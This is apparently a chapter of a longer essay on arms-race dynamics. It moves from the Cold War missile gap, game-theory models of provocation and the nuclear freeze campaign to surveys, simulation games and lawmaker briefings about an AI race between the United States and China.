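The missile gap controversy centred on a late-1957 estimate by American intelligence agencies that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The journalist Fred Kaplan traced the origins of this figure in a 1983 history, a chapter of which Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the controversy. Air Force analysts had previously predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because they thought an attack on the United States would require that many. They assumed a Moscow factory built the bombers in batches of ten. CIA analysts examined photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but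 none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built them in batches of five, so its output was about half what the Air Force believed.

That should also have cast doubt on the assumption about Soviet aims. But after Sputnik everyone could keep that assumption, since the Soviets might have switched from bombers to missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the same number. Most of the CIA's sceptics agreed, because they too believed the Soviet Union wanted a force that could destroy America's.

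In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a war hero who worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas ICBM, heard from Air Force contacts that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. He told Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, and they confronted CIA director Allen Dulles. An investigation confirmed the CIA's count of six ICBM tests and found that Lanphier's contacts had probably included shorter-range missiles in theirs. Lanphier objected that Convair needed at least 20 tests to make a missile reliable, so a country about to deploy 100 of them must have run more than six. Over the following months, the CIA's analysts accepted his reasoning but concluded that the count was correct and that the Soviets would not deploy 100 missiles as soon as forecast.

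The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm because he wanted the West to think he was ahead. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history from the early 1970s (Parkinson and Potter, 2011). American officers asking for more missiles also wanted the West to think Khrushchev was ahead.

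### Forecasts and launchers

Parkinson and Potter compare the agencies' main estimate of this period, completed in February 1960, with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

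The agencies' main mistake was to assume that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the missile they kept testing. It flew well, but it was huge and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. American analysts knew about the tests, but they did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

The Army and Navy made the most accurate forecast, that the Soviets would have only 50 missiles by mid-1961. Few people took it seriously, because both services were competing with the Air Force for money and a low estimate suited them. The Navy's intelligence chief had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. An estimate that suits its author can still be the most accurate, so motive alone is a poor way to choose between estimates.

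Very few people outside the intelligence agencies knew that the agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets would have. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors, including RAND, which advised the Air Force, so RAND's strategists saw only Air Force figures. To be cautious, they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, without knowing that some agencies expected 50. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959 that a surprise attack might destroy America's ability to retaliate. He said that simple missile counts were beside the point, but his argument still made the missile gap intellectually respectable. Wohlstetter probably believed what he wrote, but he could still be misled by figures from the Air Force, which had a stake in the debate.

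In January 1960 the Senate held its roughest hearing on the missile gap. A year earlier, the Secretary of Defense had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor now said there was no gap, because analysts were estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. CIA Director Allen Dulles replied that the evidence had also improved, but the senators remained sceptical.

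Eisenhower had reasons for calm that he could not reveal. An aide had shown him how the bomber estimates went wrong, and he had photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that Congress didn't know existed. But the U-2 had not photographed every place where missiles might be. Parkinson and Potter say the controversy led directly to the flight of 1 May 1960, which was meant to photograph suspected launch sites. The Soviets shot the plane down. Two weeks later, a summit in Paris where Eisenhower had hoped to make progress on a nuclear test ban collapsed. The alarm therefore damaged the prospects for an agreement before it produced many new missiles.

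John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. According to John Helgerson's CIA history, *Getting to Know the President*, he asked Dulles in July how the country stood in the missile race, and Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says Kennedy "chose to believe the Air Force numbers". He may have been sincere, but he had little reason to look for lower estimates.

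### The photographs of 1961

To disprove the gap, analysts had to show that missiles were absent from an enormous country. In February 1961 the CIA's chief estimator, Sherman Kent, wrote in *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a draft briefing note, that the agency had detected nearly all successful Soviet launches. It had no comparable record of where missiles were deployed. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, had photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, but covering the likely sites took further missions. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said that Khrushchev was bluffing.

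The new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that he saw no gap. The White House hurriedly said it had reached no conclusion, and Republicans called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", as Time reported in *The Missile Gap Flap*.

The agencies corrected their estimate on 21 September. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, Office of the Historian text) put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers, with no marked increase expected in the coming months. The Air Force's intelligence chief still thought there had been about 50 in the middle of the year. The other agencies expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, a range that contains the true figure of 91. They also found 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, so the threat was greater to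 America's allies than to America itself.

Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the claim of a missile gap, published the main finding four days later. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American nuclear forces were stronger than Soviet ones.

### Why the build-up went on

By then many people had already benefited from belief in the gap. The Air Force had an argument for more bombers as well as more missiles, Convair had a better market, and the Democrats had won an election. Khrushchev had appeared strong for several years. Exaggerating a rival's strength is one of the routes of amplification described earlier. In this case the Air Force supplied the figures, and politicians and journalists spread them.

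When Kennedy and McNamara took office, the government had not yet officially dismissed the missile gap, and they looked for ways to close it. They found that the quickest was to speed up production of Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, as Shapley (2013) describes in *Promise and Power*. This was probably one of the alarm's better results, because American bombers really were vulnerable on the ground, and a country has less need to fire first if its missiles are on submarines the enemy cannot find.

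The land-based programme is harder to justify. The political scientist Desmond Ball reported in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that White House advisers thought a few hundred Minuteman missiles would be enough. McNamara thought 950 was the smallest number he could get through Congress, and the final figure was 1,000. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, another White House adviser, Carl Kaysen, asked whether the plans were based on an exaggerated estimate of Soviet strength, but had little effect.

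By December 1963, a new estimate recorded by the Office of the Historian put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers at 105 to 120, and the budget director, Kermit Gordon, was urging President Johnson to approve a slightly smaller missile force than McNamara wanted. In his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, he said that intelligence was now solid and that the two plans differed by at most about 4 per cent of missiles and aircraft. Congress still expected a further strategic build-up despite the corrected estimate, and one argument against the smaller force was that the first military budget without such a build-up would be hard to get accepted.

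Publicity was only partly responsible for this build-up. Eisenhower had already approved Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Polaris, and Sputnik alone would have frightened Congress. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies still believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBMs, so a cautious planner could defend building ahead of them. But McNamara conceded in a 1967 speech that the United States had built more than it needed because it had been unsure of Soviet plans, and that the Soviets had probably reacted to the American build-up. By 1970 they had more ICBMs than the Americans. Their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was another reason for the Soviet build-up, so the missile gap was only partly to blame for it.

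### What a provocateur can do with one message

The economics paper *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models when a third party can start a conflict between two rivals just by speaking in public. Countries A and B each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. If both are dovish, each gets 0. A country that is dovish while the other is hawkish loses d. A hawkish country loses c, an amount only it knows, and gains µ if the other is dovish. If p is the probability that its rival will be hawkish, a country prefers to be hawkish when µ + (d − µ)p is greater than c.

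If d is larger than µ, a higher p makes hawkishness more attractive, so each side's aggression prompts the other's. Economists call this strategic complements. If d is smaller than µ, a higher p makes a country more likely to back down, which economists call strategic substitutes.

Baliga and Sjöström then add an "extremist" in country A, who knows A's cost and sends one public message before the countries choose. The extremist can say anything without penalty, and the message proves nothing. Everyone knows whether the extremist is a provocateur, who wants A to be hawkish, or a pacifist, who wants A to be dovish. Both types want B to be dovish.

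Suppose that µ is 2, d is 6 and each country's cost of being hawkish is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. Each country is then more inclined to be hawkish if it expects the other to be. Without an extremist, each country is hawkish if its cost is below 3.3, which happens a third of the time. A provocateur provokes only if A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4, because in that range A will be dovish if left alone but hawkish if frightened. B knows this, so when it hears a provocation it expects A to turn hawkish and becomes hawkish itself with a probability of 60 per cent, which is enough to make A hawkish too.

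The provocateur also does harm by staying silent, because B then infers that A is not one of the waverers, who would have been peaceful, and becomes slightly more suspicious. Overall, the chance that both countries are dovish falls from 44 to 36 per cent, and the chance that both are hawkish rises from 11 to 18 per cent. Every type of leader in both countries is worse off, including A's most hawkish ones, who would prefer a less hostile rival.

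A pacifist can't reverse this. Everyone knows the pacifist wants both sides to be dovish and would send the calming message whatever A's cost was, so B learns nothing from it.

If the numbers are swapped, so that µ is 6 and d is 2, aggression makes the other side back down. A provocateur who emboldened B would make A retreat, so he has nothing useful to say. The pacifist, however, can hold what Baliga and Sjöström call a peace rally when A is wavering. B takes the rally as a sign that A will give way, so B becomes more hawkish, which frightens A into dovishness. A's chance of being hawkish falls from 43 to 36 per cent, while B's rises from 43 to 46. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which wanted its own country to disarm even if the Soviets did not. Such a rally may or may not make peace more likely, but it leaves A worse off.

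The missile gap fits this model only partly. Like Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur, Symington and the Air Force generals wanted a more hawkish policy from their own country and spoke in public. But the provocateur knows something true about his own country and works by alarming the enemy, whereas the missile-gap campaigners alarmed Americans directly with a false claim about the Soviet Union. Their approach didn't require a Soviet reaction, but it did require an audience that couldn't check the figures.

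An extension of the model is closer to American politics. In it, if B's leader gains enough popularity by answering a provocation aggressively, the hawkish response becomes the only stable one, even if both sides would like to renegotiate. Staying calm hurt Eisenhower politically, and McNamara expected the same if he asked for too few missiles.

Khrushchev seems to have assumed strategic substitutes, meaning that fear of Soviet missiles would make the West give ground, especially over Berlin. Instead, the Americans built more missiles. Baliga and Sjöström point out that people argued throughout the Cold War about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union retreat or retaliate. Khrushchev's bluff shows that misjudging how an opponent will respond could badly hurt the bluffer too.

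### What the rivals can do for themselves

Talk between the rivals can work better than a pacifist's speech. In an earlier paper, *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström model two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. Almost every type of government would rather not build if its rival didn't either. A very few types would build in any case, and neither government knows the other's type.

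Suppose that building weapons costs each country between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely, that being unarmed against an armed rival means a loss of 12, and that arming alone brings a gain of 0.01. Only one government in a thousand would build whatever its rival did. But a government whose cost is only slightly higher will also build, in case its rival is one of these. This raises the share that builds to about 0.2 per cent, which leads governments with slightly higher costs to build too, and so on until everyone builds. This is the only equilibrium, even though almost every government would prefer not to build if its rival didn't.

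If each government first announces whether it is a hawk or a dove, all of them, including the most aggressive, would like to be taken for doves. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which some governments still call themselves hawks. The toughest claim to be doves and build anyway. The large majority, for whom building costs more, also say they are doves, and hold back if the other side says the same. Those in between say they are hawks, because they most want to know what the other side will do. If both sides say they are hawks, they recognise each other as this middle type and don't build, but if one says hawk and the other says dove, both build.

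Removing the middle group from the doves breaks the chain of fear, because an ordinary government no longer faces an unbroken series of slightly tougher ones. With the figures above, both countries hold back about 85 per cent of the time, compared with never when they cannot talk. One remaining risk is that a government trusts a false dove, as Britain did when it signed a naval agreement with Hitler in 1935.

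This works only if nearly everyone prefers joint restraint, so it can't resolve a prisoner's dilemma. The paper also gives Ronald Reagan as an example of a hawkish message that didn't prevent agreement, since he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and later concluded arms control talks with it. The paper mentions this only in passing and leaves out the millions of people who were demanding such talks.

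### The freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, drafted a *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. The proposal set the same terms for both countries and was short enough to print on a ballot paper. In June 1982 perhaps a million people marched in New York to support disarmament. That November, voters in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on the freeze approved it.

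Physicians gave the campaign much of its authority. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility toured American cities and described what a bomb would do to each one and its hospitals. In 1980 Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist, and Evgeny Chazov, who treated the Soviet leadership, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. In 1982 American and Soviet doctors discussed the effects of nuclear war for an hour on Soviet national television. The missile gap had been an argument among Americans about Russians, whereas people in both countries heard the doctors' warning from experts on both sides, which is much closer to common knowledge.

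In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science*. They calculated that smoke and dust from a 5,000-megaton war could block sunlight and lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. If they were right, a country that struck first might starve even if nobody fired back. Soviet scientists ran their own models and presented the danger jointly with the Americans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and predicted much milder cooling. Later researchers have again found severe effects, and the amount of smoke remains the main uncertainty.

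Scholars disagree about how much difference the freeze campaign made. Reagan entered office with a large weapons programme and little interest in talks. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and in May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, concluded in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped bring American governments, including Reagan's, to the negotiating table. Lawrence Wittner went further in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), crediting the worldwide movement with much of the change in policy. His evidence includes the recollection of Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election.

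The sceptics also have a good case, since the two countries never adopted a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983 and voted money for the new MX missile the same month. David Meyer described in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) how politicians took up the movement's language and diluted its demand. American missiles arrived in Western Europe in November 1983 despite huge protests, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms control talks. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against a Democrat who supported the freeze.

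Other historians emphasise Reagan's own views. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), traced Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons to long before the freeze campaign. Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan became more conciliatory in January 1984, over a year before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, mainly because he had come to fear an accidental war. A NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed Soviet intelligence, and a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had depressed him. Fischer's account is still compatible with the campaign having had some influence, since a network might not have made the film without it.

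The evidence of influence on Moscow is probably stronger. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) shows how foreign scientists and physicians worked through Soviet colleagues who had access to Gorbachev. They encouraged him to stop nuclear tests unilaterally in 1985, and later to negotiate on medium-range missiles without waiting for Reagan to give up missile defence. The second step made possible the 1987 treaty eliminating both countries' ground-launched medium-range missiles. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to act. But a failing economy also gave him strong reason to cut military spending, so the scientists may have given him arguments for something he already wanted to do.

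Supporters of an arms build-up could also use news of shared danger. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible and said this strengthened the case for missile defence and new weapons. Reagan also mentioned nuclear winter in an interview that year. Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), found that the theory had little direct effect on American policy.

The campaign probably made Reagan offer talks earlier and helped Gorbachev accept compromises, but a treaty also required a change of Soviet leader. This doesn't contradict Baliga and Sjöström's finding about pacifists, whose only tool is a message that proves nothing. The freeze campaigners had votes, which could make a build-up politically risky, and the physicians and climate scientists had evidence. The campaign also asked both countries to stop, so it avoided the main weakness of a peace rally, which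 is that it encourages the other side to push harder.

### Missiles and models

The most useful precedent for AI may be a dispute in early 1960 over suspected Soviet launch sites. The Air Force withheld its evidence on the sites until a committee of the intelligence agencies made it hand the evidence over. The committee examined about 95 sites and could confirm only one, the known test range. AI companies are now in a similar position to the Air Force, because they are among the best judges of rival models and also ask governments for money and lighter rules. A legislator who hears that a rival is about to pull ahead can ask to see the evidence and have someone with no stake in the answer examine it.

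Such a claim is easier to check than it was in 1960 if the model has been released. Anyone can test a released model, whereas no American had ever seen a Soviet ICBM. Unreleased models are harder to check than missiles were. A missile launcher was large and immobile, needed a railway nearby and took well over a year to build, so a few good photographs could settle the argument. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are training or how capable the result is. The trained model is also a set of files that somebody can copy to another building.

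The correction also came four years after Sputnik, too late to stop much of the build-up, even though the missiles took years to deploy. If the leading AI companies are only months apart, an exaggerated claim about a rival could lead them to speed up before anyone had time to disprove it.

The freeze campaigners had some advantages that people worried about AI lack. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while researchers still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Each superpower already had enough warheads to deter the other, so neither would have lost much security by stopping, whereas an AI company that stops while it is behind may lose its business. A freeze on AI would also delay products that people want, which a freeze on nuclear weapons would not have done.

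## How the public, lawmakers and players in exercises respond to talk of an AI race

A little of the evidence on how people respond to talk of an AI race comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show a message to some people, keep it from others and compare their answers. This is a much cleaner test than working out the freeze campaign's effect on its audience from votes and memoirs, as historians have to. There is also a lot of polling, along with accounts from people who have run simulated races or briefed lawmakers.

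### An experiment from 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. They tested three messages about a race with China, and describe the test in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019).

All participants first read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on military and surveillance systems. One group, chosen at random, read nothing else, while the other groups read a short news article. The nationalist article quoted a senior National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The arms-race article quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The common-humanity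 article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made the arms race worse. They also said how far they agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

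Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment but doing little to raise support for cooperation. The chapter puts the fall at 27 per cent, while GovAI's *Executive summary* calls it slight. Both can be right, because average agreement was weak to begin with, so a small drop on the scale can be a large percentage fall. The nationalist article had no clear effect, but the experiment would probably have missed a shift of less than a fifth of a point on the five-point scale, because each group had about 500 people and roughly one in eight gave no opinion, as GovAI's *Appendix C* shows.

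The article quoting Hawking contained the same warning about war, so it is odd that it had no clear effect either. Perhaps the appeal to common humanity weakened the warning, or perhaps people took Musk more seriously on this subject. Luck may also have played a part, because testing three articles against two statements gave six chances for a result to look significant. Since the warning worked in only one of the two articles that contained it, the study gives limited support to the idea that warning people about arms races works.

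A bigger limitation is that even the comparison group read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares the effects of adding different things to news of a race, and can't show how the news itself affects people who hadn't heard it. Critics of race framing mostly worry about that effect.

Many respondents also saw no conflict between cooperating with China and investing more in the military. Among those who wanted cooperation, 29 per cent also wanted more military investment. The correlation between the two answers was close to zero, at −0.05, and only −0.12 among people who had read Musk's warning. A politician who told these people about competitive pressure could have won their support for a build-up, a treaty or both. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely.

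In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half the sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate China's. Forty-six per cent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52 per cent said the same of Chinese research. Yet that year one analyst had estimated China's AI capability at about half of America's. Zhang and Dafoe warned that exaggerating Chinese strength could worsen tensions, and called for research on how accurate information would change opinion.

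Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many were unsure. Pew asked for a direct comparison and Zhang and Dafoe did not, so nobody can say exactly how much opinion moved. But many people who hear a speaker say today that China is ahead will already think so.

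### What people say when leadership has a price

Most polls from 2025 and 2026 ask everyone the same question, so they measure opinion rather than the effect of a message. Their results depend heavily on whether the question mentions a downside.

In the spring of 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, and 37 per cent gave a 10. The same share, 72 per cent, scored their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. RAND took this as broad agreement with the White House, which had described AI as a race for global dominance. A year later, Pew Research Center found that 43 per cent thought American leadership extremely or very important. The lower figure may not reflect a fall in support, because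 RAND's 72 per cent includes scores as low as 6, and Pew's figure is close to the share who gave RAND a 10.

None of these questions asked people to give anything up. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research made voters choose, and most preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. TIME had earlier reported a poll in which large majorities of both parties' voters doubted that the country should race ahead without rules to compete with China.

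Some of this polling comes from interested parties. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported that Americans preferred guardrails and copyright protection to leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign paid for the survey, and its members include actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. RAND's question has a milder bias in the opposite direction, because it includes no trade-off and hardly anyone objects to leadership without one.

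Most Americans want the US to lead in AI, and most would also accept rules that might cost it the lead, so campaigners on either side can truthfully claim a majority. The polls suggest that years of talk about an AI race haven't persuaded most voters to give up on regulation, but they can't show whether support for regulation would be higher without that talk.

RAND's researchers also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, after controlling for sex, education and age, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND's explanation is that familiarity makes people keen to seize the technology's opportunities. If so, teaching the public about AI could strengthen the wish to be first without any mention of a rival, though a correlation in one survey is weak evidence for that. An equally possible explanation is that enthusiasts both use AI more and want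 their country to excel at it.

For coordination between countries, opinion outside the United States matters too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation of AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for joint rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most. Respondents who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety relative to innovation, which fits the idea that news of danger encourages restraint. But the study did not test whether making people more worried changes their preferences, and worried people may differ from others in other ways. People can also prefer safety without wanting it enforced jointly with a rival, an approach that appealed more to those who already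 favoured international cooperation at some cost to sovereignty.

### Who talks about a race

Race framing was already common before chatbots made AI widely known. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. Its report, *Mainframes* (2020), counted those that described AI as a competition, whether an arms race, a "Sputnik moment" or a battle for talent. The number of these articles grew over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015.

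The researchers also sorted the articles by purpose. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to demand a change or criticised the frame itself. In the United States, those who most often used it to demand a change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came from the French and Russian governments. This is roughly what one would expect if amplification were common, though it doesn't show that these speakers were insincere.

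CSET called its findings provisional, and its data end three years before ChatGPT's release. Two of the three publications specialise in defence or foreign affairs, where talk of rivals is routine. The count is still useful evidence against the idea that race talk had taken over coverage of AI by 2019.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post of January 2026, offers a rougher measure for Congress. Its author used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members, and most of the rest mentioned China. The post lists 21 members who appear to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. Judging by its descriptions, seven of them worry mainly or only about losing the race. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame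 by comparison".

The author admits that the scoring is noisy, and public statements can differ from private beliefs and from votes. But the list is evidence against what people who warn about AI often hope, that politicians who understand how powerful it could become will want to slow it down. A third of these politicians seem to have understood this and drawn the opposite conclusion.

Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Republicans in Congress have used talk of an AI arms race to argue for lighter regulation, faster permits, more coal power for data centres and exemptions from environmental rules for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, has used it to argue for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*,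 "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", and industry lobbyists know this as well as legislators do.

Roll Call describes no proposal for a restraint that America and China would adopt together. Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, complained that his colleagues kept repeating that they had to win without saying what their strategy was. Voters may be tiring of talk of winning too. Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll, thought the race might make data centres more acceptable to some Republicans. But he noted that voters had mostly rejected a similar bargain over the war in Iran, when they were told to accept higher energy prices for the sake of national security.

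### Forty-three simulated races

Role-playing exercises are meant to show what people would do if they were in charge of a racing company or country, which polls can't. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players take the parts of the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

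In the games, the companies generally ended up racing. The players running them stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it inside the company. As the race went on, American companies tended to side with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Several teams often reached the decisive technology at the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc was about to lose, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Theft of models or of the secrets behind them was among the most common events. Such theft would make it hard for a company to keep a lead gained by cutting corners.

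Cooperation was difficult, and governments usually brought it about. They could slow their companies down only after nationalising them or drawing them into public-private partnerships. Even after players agreed to slow progress and concentrate on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nonetheless say that good outcomes almost always required coordination. They also came to believe that agreements between rival states often need a guarantee that each will keep its autonomy and its own form of government. Such a guarantee reduces the harm of losing the race, which should make restraint easier in most of the race models discussed earlier.

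In these games, the organisers make competitive pressure close to common knowledge from the first turn, and the players still race. This suggests that, as in a prisoner's dilemma, knowing about the pressure is not enough to prevent a race unless somebody can impose or enforce restraint.

The exercise can't settle the matter, though. Its designers built it to resemble a race and to make people aware of catastrophic risks, so it is no surprise that players raced and the results were alarming. Players also faced no real consequences for losing a simulated war. The evidence comes from the recollections of three people who had spent years running the game. A better test would give some groups a version in which players didn't begin by assuming that their rivals were racing, and see whether they cooperated more.

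### Briefing British lawmakers

Lawmakers can impose a restraint, and the most detailed account of briefing them is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from all the main parties. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

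Around four in five of the people briefed knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. After a briefing of about 45 minutes, García Martínez asked them to sign a public statement. One in three, or roughly two dozen, did. Staffers and MPs who saw the text beforehand had said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. It warns of danger but doesn't mention rivals or a race, so the campaign's success is weak evidence of how lawmakers would react to a campaign about competitive pressure.

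The subject did come up indirectly when one parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Someone who believes that sees no need for a law. Publicising competitive pressure would correct the mistake by explaining that a board may fear a rival more than an accident, and this is probably the best argument for it in the British material. Other parliamentarians suspected that chief executives who warn of extinction are advertising their products to investors. García Martínez would reply that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

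*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that by February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person, and that the campaign had signatures from more than 100 parliamentarians. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and each new signature took less work. This is what one would expect if lawmakers were themselves in something like an assurance game, where a published list of names helps by making support common knowledge.

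Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, put the total at more than 110 and the success rate at about one in two. Since only a third of the first 70 had signed, the later briefings must have succeeded more than half the time. A better pitch may explain some of that improvement, but some is probably due to selection, because a lawmaker introduced by a sympathetic colleague is more likely to agree than one who answered a cold email. García Martínez also credits outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress.

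All these figures come from the campaigners and lack a comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the same lawmakers would have signed after receiving the statement by post, or after another year of reading the news. ControlAI could have tested this with little extra effort. It began by writing to every UK lawmaker and took well over a year to meet those who replied, so it could have randomised the order of the briefings and also asked lawmakers who were still waiting for one to sign the statement.

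Signatures from individual legislators also don't amount to a policy. The five legislatures have around 1,700 members between them, so the supporters make up about 6 per cent. Some did more than sign. MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles, the Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, and peers repeatedly asked ministers about the government's plans. One supporter proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would define superintelligent AI as a threat to national security. Parliament had not yet discussed the amendment when Andrea Miotti reported it in March 2026. By then the campaign's aim had moved from binding rules to a prohibition, which not everyone who signed the original statement had endorsed.

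García Martínez began raising practical steps earlier in conversations after one parliamentarian interrupted a warning to say that he or she could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". The nuclear freeze had solved this problem with a demand short enough to fit on a ballot paper. ControlAI's more complicated 2025 policy proposed a regulator that would license the training of very large models and could forbid superintelligence, with further licences for computing companies and some app developers. A prohibition is easier to explain than a licensing system, but much harder to get.

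García Martínez's 2025 article doesn't mention China. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked why, she replied, posting as leticiagarcia, that China "does come up" in the briefings, but didn't say how often. She tells lawmakers that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable, but that doesn't address what should happen if China carries on. British politicians may press this point less than American ones, because few of them think Britain could win a race for superintelligence.

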